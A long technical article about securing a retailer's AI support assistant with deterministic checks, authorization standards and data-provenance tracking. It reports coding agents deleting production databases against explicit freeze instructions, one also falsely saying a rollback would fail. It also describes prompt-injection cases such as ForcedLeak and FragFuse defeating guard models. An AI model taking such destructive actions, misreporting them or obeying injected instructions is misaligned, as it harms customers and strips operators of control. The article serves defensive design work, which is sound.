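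The system blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers had assembled from known techniques. It also wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, all of them legitimate database queries that resembled an attack pattern. These results have little bearing on the retailer's main problem, because a request for somebody else's order contains only a valid order number, which doesn't look suspicious. The researchers also state that the system doesn't cover tool calls made outside the modified client, so their subtitle, "No Tool Call Left Unchecked", is true only of calls made through that client.

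Baran (2026), in *Authorizing MCP tool calls at the gateway or inside the proxy*, compares two ways of checking calls outside the agent. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools. In the first, a gateway uses a policy engine to check each call and rejects forbidden ones before they reach the tool server. The gateway can only accept or reject a request. In the second, a check runs inside the proxy, the intermediate server through which the application already calls its model. This check can reject a call or change a request, for example by removing the refund tool from the list before the model receives it.

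If the application leaves the refund tool off the list it gives the model, the model won't plan to use it or waste turns retrying refused calls. But only a check on each call stops an agent that assembles its own list or contacts the tool server directly. For a visitor who hasn't signed in, the retailer can hide the refund tool to make the conversation smoother and also refuse refund calls to protect the money.

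Baran also notes that a gateway reads only part of a long request before deciding, and that a rule stops matching if a developer renames the field it checks in a tool's arguments. Denying requests when the field is missing prevents a silent approval, but customers then lose the tool until someone fixes the rule. The broadest limit he describes is that "a proxy only authorizes what crosses it". He cites guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, that requires checks at every hop and again at the tool or data system itself. Baran was writing for Cerbos, which sells authorization software for gateways and proxies, so his claim that they aren't enough is somewhat more credible.

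The downstream service is the best place to enforce rules about who owns a record, but it is often the hardest to change. An old order service may accept only one all-purpose credential, and several teams may have to agree before it accepts customers' tokens. Until then, the retailer can check ownership at tool dispatch or the gateway, as long as it records any paths that bypass this check as a finding. Rules that depend on the conversation, such as requiring the customer to press a confirmation button, need a check at dispatch even if the service has its own checks.

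### Two cases of a missed path

Large companies miss paths too. In September 2026, the security company Check Point described on its *AI Research* page a covert channel for passing commands between ChatGPT accounts. The isolated containers in which ChatGPT runs code shared an internal service, and OpenAI has since closed the path, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*.

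The Hacker News reported in November 2026 (*Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction*) that Check Point had also found a flaw in ChatGPT's HTML preview that bypassed Lockdown Mode. Check Point's head of research called the flaw "an alternative path around that security boundary". OpenAI had fixed it on 18 September.

Both were failures of complete mediation, since a barrier existed but another route bypassed it. OpenAI says that Lockdown Mode doesn't guarantee against leaks, and that risk may remain through connected apps, unforeseen combinations of capabilities and new techniques. The retailer should therefore list the paths again whenever it adds a feature, even one that seems unrelated to security. For instance, a preview of formatted returns labels would give the browser a new way to load content, and the chat window's image rule might not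 apply to it.

### What AuthZEN standardises

Once the retailer has several enforcement points, each needs a way to check with a decision point whether to proceed. The Authorization API 1.0, often called AuthZEN after the working group that wrote it, standardises the request and response. The OpenID Foundation's *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026) records that members of this standards body approved it by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions.

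*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale) defines a request with three required parts and one optional part. The subject is the person or machine that wants to act, the action is what they want to do, and the resource is what they want to do it to. The optional context adds circumstances such as the time. For the broken parcel, the order service would send the customer's account as the subject, "read" as the action and order 4417 as the resource. The answer contains a decision, true or false, and the enforcement point must block the operation if it is false.

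Unlike XACML, the newer standard has only these two values for a successful evaluation, so the retailer's own code still has to fail closed if the decision point doesn't reply. The answer can also include a reason or a request for step-up authentication, which is a further identity check before a more sensitive action.

The standard also lets an enforcement point send several access requests at once and have the decision point stop at the first denial, which helps when a refund depends on more than one permission. The enforcement point can also request a list of the resources a subject may view. Retrieval code could use that list to exclude forbidden documents before it searches.

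With a shared format, the retailer can use the same policy for the order service, the refund function and a gateway. It can also switch decision point suppliers without rewriting all three. But Gazitt and colleagues don't specify the policy language, the decision point's internal design, or how an enforcement point proves its identity. The OpenID Foundation's announcement of related drafts mentions both gateways and downstream systems as enforcement points, so the retailer can still choose where to put them.

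The standard also can't guarantee that the facts sent to the decision point are true. Many decision points keep no records and rely on the enforcement point to send every relevant fact, and the specification requires the decision point to trust what it receives. The retailer must therefore ensure that none of those facts come from the model's output.

The retailer also has to check whether this customer may read order 4417, not just whether they may call the order tool. Every signed-in customer may call the tool, so checking that permission doesn't protect anyone's order unless the policy also examines the order number. A message in the working group's mailing-list thread *Updated COAZ proposal* draws the same distinction between permission to call a file-reading tool and permission to read the object behind it.

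### Why the Model Context Protocol needs a policy point

If the retailer offers its five tools through MCP, the chat application gets their names, descriptions and expected arguments from a tool server, which also runs the calls. Microsoft observes in its April 2026 post that the protocol has no built-in point for checking a call against a policy before it runs. Anyone can host a tool server, and the tool descriptions go directly to the model, so a malicious server can hide instructions in them.

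Requiring a valid access token doesn't close the gap. Baran notes that OAuth, the usual standard for such tokens, establishes whether the holder may access a server but not which records a particular call may access. When the token belongs to the agent, there is also no standard way for the token to identify the person the agent is acting for, so the confused deputy problem arises again.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is open-source software, in public preview, that sits between the application and its tool servers. It scans tool descriptions before the model receives them, checks each call against written rules and inspects the responses. Because it checks each call separately, it doesn't yet detect sequences of calls that are harmful only in combination. For example, the rules might permit both reading order 4417 and emailing a transcript, even when the two calls together send a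 customer's address to a stranger.

A draft specification from the AuthZEN group would standardise how an MCP policy point requests an access decision. In *Getting Cozy with COAZ*, Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026) give the example of a call that fetches a customer's record. The subject comes from the access token, the record number comes from the tool's arguments, and the agent's identity goes into the context, so the model can choose which record to request but not whose permissions apply. Either a gateway or the tool server can enforce the decision. The OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN Working Group* page still lists the specification as a draft, so the retailer should expect details to change.

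If the five tools are ordinary functions inside the chat application, tool dispatch already provides this enforcement point, so the retailer doesn't need MCP or a gateway for it. Either way, the order service should keep its own check for requests that come from elsewhere.

### Enforcement points for the support assistant

Tracing all eight outcomes backwards puts the main check for entries 1, 3 and 6 in the service that holds the record. The mail and payment services can't make this check for entries 4 and 7 because they work for the whole company and have no record of who is in the chat. The check for those entries belongs one step earlier, in the functions that send transcripts and issue refunds. All of the assistant's paths to the two services go through these functions, provided that no other part of the assistant has a credential for the same services. The check for entry 2 belongs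 at display because the browser makes the request. The checks for entries 5 and 8 also belong there because display is the first point after the model where code has the finished answer.

| | Prohibited outcome | Last irreversible step | Main enforcement point | Other points that help | Path to watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email address changed to one the account holder has not confirmed | Someone resets the password through the new address | Account service, before it saves the address | Tool dispatch, by holding the call until the holder confirms | Other programs that can edit accounts |
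| 2 | Browser sends data to an unapproved server | The browser requests the web address | Display | Context assembly, by leaving out delivery notes | New features that show formatted content |
| 3 | Order shown to a person not signed in to the account that placed it | The text appears on that person's screen | Order service | Memory writes, by attaching notes to one account | Stored copies of orders |
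| 4 | Transcript emailed to an address the person has not proved to be theirs | The mail service sends the message | Transcript function, before it contacts the mail service | Session entry, by withholding the tool | Other code with a mail credential |
| 5 | Answer about returns that contradicts the returns page | The customer acts on the answer | Display | Retrieval, by supplying the current returns page | Words shown before the check finishes |
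| 6 | Refunds on an order exceed what the customer paid | The payment service sends the money | Payment service | Tool dispatch, by refusing a repeated call | Two refund requests that arrive together |
| 7 | Refund for a person not signed in to the account that placed the order | The payment service sends the money | Refund function, before it contacts the payment service | Order service, by confirming who placed the order | Other code with a payment credential |
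| 8 | False statement that a refund or address change has gone through | None, since the retailer can correct it | Display | Tool dispatch, by recording whether the call succeeded | Requests that time out and then fail |

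## Classifying controls as deterministic, probabilistic, model-based or human

The main check for three of the retailer's eight outcomes happens at display, but the code that deletes images there is more dependable than the second model that evaluates answers about returns. The type column in the review's table records this difference.

### Four types and four questions

A deterministic control is code that applies a fixed rule to data the model cannot write. It guarantees a stated property if the code is correct and nothing can bypass it. A probabilistic control is a statistical detector or score, separate from the assistant's model, that makes an outcome less likely but does not rule it out. A model-based control depends on a language model's judgement or obedience. Examples are system prompts, trained refusals and second models used as judges. A human control is a person who must approve,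 review or reverse an action.

Four questions sort any control:

1. Who or what decides?
2. From which inputs?
3. Can the model or an attacker write those inputs?
4. What does the control guarantee if it works as built?

By these questions, the refund function's check on who owns an order is deterministic, because code determines the owner from the retailer's own records. Suppose the retailer also scans delivery notes for injected instructions with a trained classifier, a program that has learned from examples to categorize text. Its output depends on the note itself, which an attacker may have written, and testing can establish only a detection rate for notes like those in the test.

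Question 1 is about what makes the decision, which may differ from what carries it out. Almost every control ends in a line of code that blocks something. For example, code always drops the delivery note when the classifier's score passes a threshold, but the control is still probabilistic because the decision depends on the classifier's score.

Question 3 also needs care, because the model supplies the order number that the rule inspects in a refund call, and an attacker may supply the web address that the rule inspects for an image. The model must not be able to write the facts that the rule compares these values with, such as the order record, the session or the list of approved image servers.

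### Why four types and not two

In its July 2025 post, Microsoft sorts defences into two classes. A probabilistic defence can make an attack less likely but may miss some instances because of randomness in the system. A deterministic defence guarantees by design that a particular attack will fail, even if the system contains an LLM. Microsoft counts hardened system prompts, Spotlighting and its trained classifier, Prompt Shields, as probabilistic. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025), which surveys defences against indirect prompt injection, makes a similar distinction and classes detection, prompting and fine-tuning as probabilistic.

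Two classes are enough to answer question 4, the most important question. But with only two, a sentence in a system prompt and a fraud score belong to the same class, even though they fail for different reasons.

An attacker can use persuasive text to influence a model-based control. A fraud score calculated from refund histories is unaffected by a customer's claim that the manager has already agreed, but a model asked to judge the refund reads that claim and may accept it. The model used as a control may also share the assistant's weaknesses, especially if the retailer rents both from the same supplier. Baracaldo describes an attack called FragFuse that split an unwanted instruction into pieces and mixed them with harmless content in an agent's long-term memory. It defeated three separate model-based guard systems, as well as rules written into the prompts of four agents.

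Model-based controls also change when the model does. If the supplier replaces the model behind the support assistant, the same system prompt may produce different behaviour, so the retailer has to repeat its tests even though it edited nothing. This difference from Prompt Shields is less clear-cut, since Microsoft continually updates that too.

The border between probabilistic and model-based controls isn't sharp. A trained injection classifier reads text, and an attacker can look for wording that it scores as harmless. Díaz and colleagues describe guard models as typically smaller AI models trained to act as classifiers, and group them with adversarial training under reasoning-based defences. For the retailer's table, a workable rule is to call a detector probabilistic if it only returns a score learned from examples, and model-based if it follows a written instruction each time it runs.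 A borderline detector should be tested both for its error rate and for whether the text it reads can manipulate its result.

### Controls that look deterministic

Microsoft's definition mentions randomness, but removing the randomness would not make a model deterministic in the sense a review needs. Most LLMs have a setting called temperature that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so in principle the same text produces the same answer. But the retailer needs a guarantee about every text a customer might send. An attacker whose first message fails can reword it, and if the model wrongly approves a message at temperature zero, it will approve that message every time.

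At ordinary settings, a model can make different decisions even on the same text. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) gave three models from different families the same system prompt, which required explicit approval before any dangerous action, and had each judge 150 cases five times. The researchers conclude that a single run should not be treated as a measurement. Of the 2,249 calls that completed, 85 (nearly 4 per cent) produced no decision that a program could read, so a model acting as judge needs ordinary code around it that fails closed.

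*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, proposes stating safety properties for such systems as probabilities, for example that the chance of an agent reading data without prior authentication is below 0.01. A probability bound suits the wrong promises in entry 5 on the retailer's list. It doesn't suit the survey's example, because a few lines of code in the order service can refuse unauthenticated requests. A bound of 0.01 would allow an average of up to 100 of these preventable breaches over 10,000 conversations.

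A coded rule can also depend on a model without appearing to. Suppose the refund function runs only if a field called "customer verified" contains "yes", and the model fills in that field. The rule is fixed and the code may be perfect, but the control is only as reliable as the model's answer. An article published by O'Reilly describes a safer design, in which the model may extract an amount from a natural-language request, but code then checks that amount against a fixed limit and the balance in the company's own records. For the broken parcel, the model can propose a refund of $40 on order 4417, and the payment service looks up what the customer paid.

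A model may write the rules that code enforces. Baracaldo cites Conseca, in which an LLM writes a policy for each context and code enforces it deterministically. If the retailer's staff used a model to draft a refund rule, then checked it and left it unchanged, the control would be deterministic. It would be model-based if a model wrote a new rule after reading the chat, even if code applied that rule strictly.

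A deterministic control can still be wrong. O'Reilly recounts ForcedLeak, a set of flaws in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents, that researchers at the security company Noma disclosed in September 2025. Instructions hidden in a web form could make the agent send customer records to an outside server. Salesforce had a list of trusted destinations, but one domain on it had expired, and the researchers registered it for about five dollars. The rule worked as written, allowing traffic to that domain because it was still on the list. The retailer's list of image servers could go stale in the same way, so someone has to be responsible for it.

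*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) states a theorem that gives the conditions for a guarantee. Let *A* be a finite set of permitted action types, and let σ be a function that takes an action, its arguments and its context, such as the user's identity, and returns a decision. Suppose σ is deterministic and correctly implemented, contains no LLM, and receives every proposed action. Then no sequence of model outputs can cause an action outside *A*, or one for which σ returns "deny".

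The theorem nearly restates its conditions, and the hard part for the retailer is showing that they hold. It also covers only which actions run, not what the model writes. A gate on refunds can't stop the assistant from telling a customer that her refund has gone through when it hasn't.

### Baracaldo's framework

Classifying a control doesn't show whether its type suits the outcome. Baracaldo's framework addresses that question by examining three dimensions. She defines a policy as a set of requirements that a machine can enforce once someone has specified them. A law such as the EU's data protection regulation doesn't qualify until someone breaks it into smaller rules.

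Controls differ in three ways. The first is how strictly the policy is defined. A list of forbidden words is strict, while "prevent hateful speech" is fuzzy. The second is how hard the enforcement is. Hard mechanisms are deterministic and often come with guarantees, while soft ones rely on machine learning and may fail. The third is where in the application stack enforcement happens, which can be inside the model, for instance by adjusting its internal values as it runs, or outside it, for instance at a tool server.

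Combining definition with enforcement gives her four regions.

| Region | Policy | Enforcement | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Strict | Hard | The order service refuses requests for other customers' orders |
| Stochastic | Fuzzy | Soft, because nothing harder exists | A second model compares answers with the returns page |
| "Pretty Please" | Strict | Soft, although hard enforcement exists | The system prompt forbids showing other customers' orders |
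| Semi-stochastic | A complex instruction split into small steps | A program monitors and verifies the model's work, and repeats steps that fail | The model drafts an answer about returns, and code checks each date in it against the order |

Baracaldo considers both the deterministic and stochastic regions desirable, each for the policies that belong in it. Her example of a fuzzy policy is preventing sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter and agree with its user. Researchers are still defining sycophancy, and no deterministic method prevents it, so soft enforcement is the best option available.

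She calls a rule "Pretty Please" if it exists only as a request to the model, in a system prompt or as examples of good and bad behaviour. She thinks such rules have spread because anyone can write a prompt for any policy, which makes every policy look enforceable. She doesn't object to these prompts as guidance. The retailer can keep its sentence about other customers' orders, which may stop the model from making calls that the order service would refuse, but the table shouldn't list that sentence as the control for entry 3.

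A control's place in the stack matters because layers back each other up only if they fail independently. The retailer might write the refund limit in the system prompt, rent a model better trained against prompt injection, and have that model check its own answers. Baracaldo would count these three measures as one layer because they all depend on the same model.

She also points out that an application has to enforce many policies at once, and that these can conflict. Some guardrail software chooses which policy to apply by how closely the user's request resembles each one in meaning, which makes a decision that should be deterministic probabilistic. In the retailer's table, a rule selected this way would count as probabilistic even if the rule itself were ordinary code.

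Her scale from soft to hard has no obvious place for human approval, and it puts a fraud score close to a system prompt. The retailer therefore needs the four control types as well as her regions.

### Two deleted databases

Baracaldo's main example of "Pretty Please" enforcement is a coding agent that deleted a production database. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent. He had declared a freeze on changes, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. According to Fortune (2025), the agent still deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he later recovered the data.

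The system's architecture is better evidence of what went wrong than the agent's explanation, quoted in press reports, that it had panicked. A model's account of its own behaviour is just more generated text. According to SaaStr, development and live data shared a single database, the agent had direct access to it, and Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. The eleven warnings count as one model-based control because they all relied on the model to comply.

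Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", in a post that NDTV reproduced. Only a deterministic control can meet a requirement that something never happen. Replit began separating development databases from production ones, and its *Development and production databases* now states that the agent can read production data through a read-only copy but can't change it.

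The new guarantee covers direct changes to the production database. When a user publishes an application, Replit applies structural changes made with the agent during development (which can include deleted tables) to that database. It flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. A reviewer would therefore give separate rows to the code that blocks direct changes and the user's approval of flagged changes.

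A similar loss occurred in April 2026. A machine-written summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 that misinterpreted a routine task at PocketOS, a rental management platform. The deletion caused a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The summary doesn't mention any instruction against deleting data, so this isn't clearly a "Pretty Please" case. The incident does suggest that newer models still need access limits, since this agent could evidently reach the backups too.

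### Whether a model should ever make a security decision

Díaz and colleagues describe Google's approach as a hybrid with two layers. In the first, policy engines outside the model intercept each action and apply fixed rules. A rule might block purchases over $500 and require the user to confirm those between $100 and $500. The engines can also consider earlier actions, for example by blocking an external email just after the agent has read data from a suspicious source, unless the user approves it.

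Such rules are hard to write for a large range of actions, and they often lack context. Sending an email after reading a document may be what the user requested or a leak, and a simple rule can't distinguish the two. Google's second layer therefore uses models, including guard models and models that predict whether a plan will end badly. Díaz and colleagues say these models can handle more context but can't provide absolute guarantees, so they are inadequate on their own for critical or irreversible actions.

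O'Reilly is stricter and holds that the check on an action must be code. If a second LLM judges whether an action looks dangerous, an attacker who could fool the first may also fool the second, so the weakness has only moved to another layer. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security in agents' interactions, instead argues for permissions that adjust as the agent runs, calling static access control "structurally incapable of governing probabilistic agent behaviors."

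That claim is too strong for the retailer's most serious outcomes, because the order service refuses a stranger's request whether or not the model behind it is predictable. The claim is more persuasive for actions that are generally permitted but wrong in the circumstances, such as refunding a customer's order when she only wanted to know where it was. The ownership rule allows that refund because the order is hers.

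The best objection to the strict position is that code cannot check for some prohibited outcomes, such as the wrong answers about returns in entry 5. O'Reilly accepts this for questions such as whether an email is phishing. In those cases it still uses the model, but limits the damage by making actions reversible and requiring human review above a threshold. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether a model's judgement may *permit* an action.

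*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the rule that untrusted natural language should not directly authorize external actions. The retailer can extend this rule by letting models make a decision stricter but never more lenient. A model may hold a refund that the code would allow, or send it to staff, but it may not approve a refund that the code would refuse. An attacker who fools the model still faces every check in the code, so O'Reilly's objection is much weaker. However, some customers with valid claims will have to wait, and an attacker might use an injected delivery note to cause such a delay.

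This arrangement works for the support assistant because the assistant has only five tools, and code can check their arguments. A general agent that writes and runs programs is harder to control because nobody can list in advance everything it should be allowed to do.

### Twelve controls for the support assistant

Reviewers often can't tell a control's type from its name. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* recommends "tool chain analysis", which means assessing and blocking risky sequences of tool calls. This control would be deterministic if the retailer wrote code that blocked the assistant from emailing a transcript after reading a delivery note. It would be model-based if a model read the list of calls and judged whether it looked risky. The reviewer has to find out how each control works before filling in the type column.

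| Control | What decides | What it guarantees if it works as built | Type | Often misfiled as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order service compares the order's account with the session's | Code, from two records | No order goes to a session on another account | Deterministic | |
| The payment service caps total refunds at the amount paid | Code, from payment records | No order costs the retailer more in refunds than the customer paid | Deterministic | |
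| Display code deletes images from unapproved servers | Code, from a list of servers | The browser requests no image in an answer from a server off the list | Deterministic | |
| The order tool has a read-only credential | The order service, from the credential's permissions | The tool cannot alter an order | Deterministic | |
| A classifier scans delivery notes for injected instructions | A learned score | No single result, only a detection rate | Probabilistic | |
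| A fraud score flags unusual refund histories | A learned score | No single result, only a detection rate | Probabilistic | |
| The system prompt forbids refunds after the return period | The assistant's model | Nothing | Model-based | |
| Spotlighting marks the delivery note as untrusted | The assistant's model, which may ignore the marks | Nothing | Model-based | |
| A second model at temperature zero compares answers with the returns page | The second model | At most, the same verdict on the same text | Model-based | Deterministic |
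| The refund function requires a "customer verified" field that the model fills in | The assistant's model | No refund unless the model writes "yes" | Model-based | Deterministic |
| A member of staff approves refunds over $200 | The member of staff | No such refund without an approval | Human | Deterministic |
| A member of staff reads a weekly sample of chats | The member of staff | Someone sees the sampled chats, after the event | Human | |

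*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* makes the last of the three classification errors by listing human approval for irreversible operations as a deterministic control, along with transaction limits and approved network destinations. The code that holds the refund until someone presses a button is deterministic, which explains the classification, but it guarantees only that someone pressed the button. Whether that person correctly decides if the customer is owed $250 depends on their judgement and on whether the approval screen shows the order record or a summary written by the model.

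## Building deterministic checks on tool calls and data flows

The refund function compares the order's account with the session's to prevent entry 7, a refund for someone who isn't signed in to the account that placed the order. The comparison is one line of code, but building what surrounds it takes most of the work.

### One refund through the check

Suppose the model has read order 4417 and then calls the refund tool with the arguments "4417" and "$40". Application code intercepts the call and passes it to the check before the tool runs.

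The check first normalises the arguments, converting each to a single agreed form, here an order number and a whole number of cents. It rejects text that it could convert in more than one way, such as "40,00", which means forty in German notation but could become four thousand in code that ignores the comma. The refund function then has to use the converted values, because if it uses the model's original text, it may pay an amount that the check never examined.

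Next, the check fetches facts from the systems of record. It gets the customer's account from the session record, the order's account and delivery date from the order service, and the sums paid and already refunded from the payment service. It then uses these facts to evaluate the rule, logs the result and returns it.

```
check_refund(call, session):
    result = DENY
    try:
        number = to_order_number(call.order_number)
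        amount = to_cents(call.amount)
        order  = order_service.get(number)
        totals = payment_service.totals(number)

        if  session.account exists
        and order.account == session.account
        and today <= order.delivered_on + return_period
        and amount > 0
        and totals.refunded + amount <= totals.paid:
            result = ALLOW(number, amount)
    on error or timeout:
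        result = DENY

    if log(call, order, totals, rule_version, result) fails:
        result = DENY
    return result
```

The result starts as a denial and changes only if every condition holds, so the check fails closed. It tests that the session has an account because, if the shop accepts guest orders, an order with no account would otherwise match a visitor with no account.

Writing conditions for approval is safer than writing grounds for refusal. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, point out that a precondition blocks a call when the supporting fact is missing, whereas a prohibition lets it pass. Under the rule "deny if the return period has ended", an order with no recorded delivery date might get through.

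The pseudocode doesn't stop two refunds that arrive together, because both calls can read the same total before either payment goes out. The payment service therefore has to repeat the last comparison while holding a lock on the order's record.

Some designers make their checks fail open, which means a call proceeds if the check crashes. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) uses this design so that a bug in the check can't block legitimate work. That is reasonable in an experiment, but if the check in the refund function failed open, anyone who found an input that crashed it could get past it.

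Their experiments also show why the facts must come from records. In one test, a simulated airline customer lied to get a cancellation that the policy forbade. Agents with the checks handled the case correctly in 16 of 16 runs, and agents without them in at most one of 16. The check worked because it used the booking record in the database instead of what the customer said. Yu and colleagues' system accepts facts only from real tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's claims. The refund check has to be even stricter, because a customer's message can show that she wants a refund but not when the parcel arrived.

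### What checks did to task success

*Reason Less, Verify More* found that checks raised task success, even though security checks usually make an agent somewhat less useful. The tests used the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy and a program scores the final state of the database. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed call, even one the policy forbids. In 78 per cent of the failures, the database ended up wrong and no tool reported an error.

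Four small checks raised the success rate of GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent. A repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks the agent completed in all five trials rose from 8 to 26 per cent. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but the researchers ran that test only once and call the result suggestive.

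Success rose because a forbidden cancellation leaves the database that the benchmark scores in the wrong state, while an agent whose call is refused can still find a permitted solution. Checks should therefore help less where tools already refuse forbidden calls. The tools in τ²-bench's retail tasks do this, and there Reddy and colleagues recorded 37 successes out of 64 with a set of checks and 40 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

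*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) found smaller gains with three stronger models. With the checks, average success rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent on the airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent on the retail tasks, although one model did slightly worse on the airline tasks. These results weaken the objection that enforcing a policy must make an assistant less useful, but they don't show that customers would be happier, because a policy violation often counts as a failed task in these tests.

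### Compiling a written policy into checks

The retailer's returns policy may run to several pages, and someone has to turn it into rules. NOMOS, Yu and colleagues' system, uses a language model for this, but only before deployment. Ordinary code first splits the policy into clauses. The model then matches each clause to a condition from a fixed list five times, and the system keeps the rules that a majority of the attempts agree on. Ordinary code then repairs or discards rules that cannot work. Each remaining rule lists the tools it guards, the condition it tests and the policy sentence it came from, so a person can read it.

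On τ²-bench, the share of database-changing calls that broke the encoded policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent for the airline agent and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent for the shop agent. The airline agent made 116 changes instead of 353 but completed more tasks.

The researchers compared these rules with a model verifier, a second model that reads the whole conversation and approves or refuses each change. The figures are for the airline tasks.

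| What decides | Preparation for each version of the policy | Model calls by the check while the agent works | Success in a single trial | Success in all five trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | None | 0 | 39.2% | 20.0% |
| Rules compiled by a small model on the company's own machines | 40 model calls, no supplier's fee | 0 | 47.6% | 32.0% |
| Rules compiled by a leading commercial model | 40 model calls, $1.02 | 0 | 46.4% | 30.0% |
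| Rules written by hand | An engineer's time | 0 | 42.8% | 28.0% |
| Model verifier | Compiling a checklist | 347 in 250 conversations | 47.2% | 38.0% |

The verifier's success rates don't differ significantly from those of the first set of compiled rules, so the reasons to prefer code here are cost and predictability. An average conversation took 37.1 seconds with the verifier and 21.3 seconds with the rules. Evaluating a rule took about three millionths of a second, although a check that fetches records over a network will take longer. When the researchers switched the verifier to a model on their own machines, its rate of success in all five trials fell to 16 per cent. The rules' cost also doesn't grow with the number of customers.

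Yu and colleagues work for the company that developed NOMOS, and they built their own version of the verifier, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

### Rules that depend on where data came from

The refund check needs only the call and a few records. Other rules depend on provenance, meaning where a value came from and what influenced it. An email address in a tool call looks the same whether the customer typed it or the model copied it from a delivery note.

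Designs that track provenance usually attach two labels to data. An integrity label records whether the data came from a trusted source, and a confidentiality label records who may receive it. When the system combines two pieces of data, the result takes the less trusted integrity label and the more restrictive confidentiality label.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, separates planning from reading. One model turns the user's request into a short program of tool calls. A second model, which cannot call tools, reads untrusted material. As the program runs, the system tracks where each value came from and checks that source against a policy before each call. For the broken parcel, the program might read order 4417, find the price of the damaged item and request a refund. An instruction in the delivery note could alter a value that the second model extracts but couldn't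 add a step that emails a transcript.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues also published in 2025, lets a planner choose its actions as it goes and labels the data the planner reads. It can hide a tool result from the planner and reveal it only when necessary. Its policy blocks consequential calls once untrusted content has entered the planner's context, and prevents confidential data from reaching unauthorized destinations. The support assistant could still issue a refund after reading an order if the system kept the delivery note hidden.

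Palumbo and colleagues' system, FORGE, records every message, tool call and tool result as an event and links each event to those that may have influenced it. Before an action runs, FORGE evaluates rules over this graph. The rules are in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones, in which evaluation always ends with a definite answer. A retailer worried about injected text sending private data out by email might write:

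```
Tainted(e) :- Untrusted(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).

Private(e) :- CustomerRecord(e).
Private(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Private(f).

Deny(a)    :- EmailsTranscript(a), Tainted(a), Private(a).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and". An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on untrusted input, directly or through other events. The last line denies an email that depends on both untrusted and private data. A denial overrides any rule that would allow the action.

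This rule would be a mistake for the support assistant, because it would prevent the assistant from ever emailing a transcript after reading an order. FORGE treats each model output as dependent on everything in the context, and reading an order adds both a private record and an untrusted delivery note. A narrower rule would check only the destination and deny the email unless the customer has proved that the address is hers. The retailer doesn't need provenance tracking for this tool if the transcript function takes the address from the account record and ignores any address the model supplies.

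Palumbo and colleagues compared broad and narrow rules on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the data an agent reads during banking, travel and office tasks. They ran FIDES's policy and a narrower policy of their own inside FORGE. Both cut the attack success rate from 14.1 per cent to below 1 per cent. When there was no attack, the agent completed 33.2 per cent of its tasks under FIDES's policy and 62.5 per cent under the narrower one, compared with 83.7 per cent with neither policy. FIDES's policy ran without FIDES's own planner, so these figures may understate what FIDES itself can do.

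FORGE's guarantee depends on complete mediation and on accurate records of the facts and links.

### Results since CaMeL

Yu and colleagues report that CaMeL, in its best-known configuration, completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks in 2025, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. They add that the loss ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points across the six configurations in CaMeL's main evaluation.

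Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, later ran CaMeL with its security policies switched on and nobody available to approve blocked actions. CaMeL stopped almost every attack but completed only 38 per cent of the tasks. The model and conditions differed from those behind the 2025 figure, so the two results are compatible, but the later one is more useful to a retailer whose chat window has to work at night without staff.

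The table gives AgentDojo results for CaMeL and later systems. Each cell shows the rate without the defence and then with it. Only changes within a row are comparable, because the researchers used different models and attacks.

| Defence | Agent's model | Tasks completed when there was no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, as Hempel and colleagues ran it | GPT-4.1 | 82.7% → 38.0% | 47.0% → 0.2% |
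| FIDES's policy inside FORGE | GPT-4o | 83.7% → 33.2% | 14.1% → 0.6% |
| FORGE's narrower policy | GPT-4o | 83.7% → 62.5% | 14.1% → 0.9% |
| NOMOS, banking tasks only | Gemma 4 26B | 79.2% → 70.8% | 46.5% → 0.0% |
| Kairos | GPT-4.1 | 82.7% → 85.1% | 47.0% → 2.7% |

Kairos is Hempel and colleagues' own system. It let more attacks through than CaMeL but did not measurably reduce the agent's usefulness. The agent completed slightly more tasks with Kairos, but this result comes from a single run and may be due to chance.

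### Holding an action until more is known

A check that can only allow or deny a call has to decide when the call arrives, and Hempel and colleagues argue that this is often too early. In their example, a coding agent follows a web guide's instructions to install a hook, a script that runs whenever someone saves a change to the project's history. Many legitimate projects use hooks, so refusing them all would block ordinary work. Allowing this one would install an attacker's script, whose purpose becomes clear only when it runs and tries to send out a private key.

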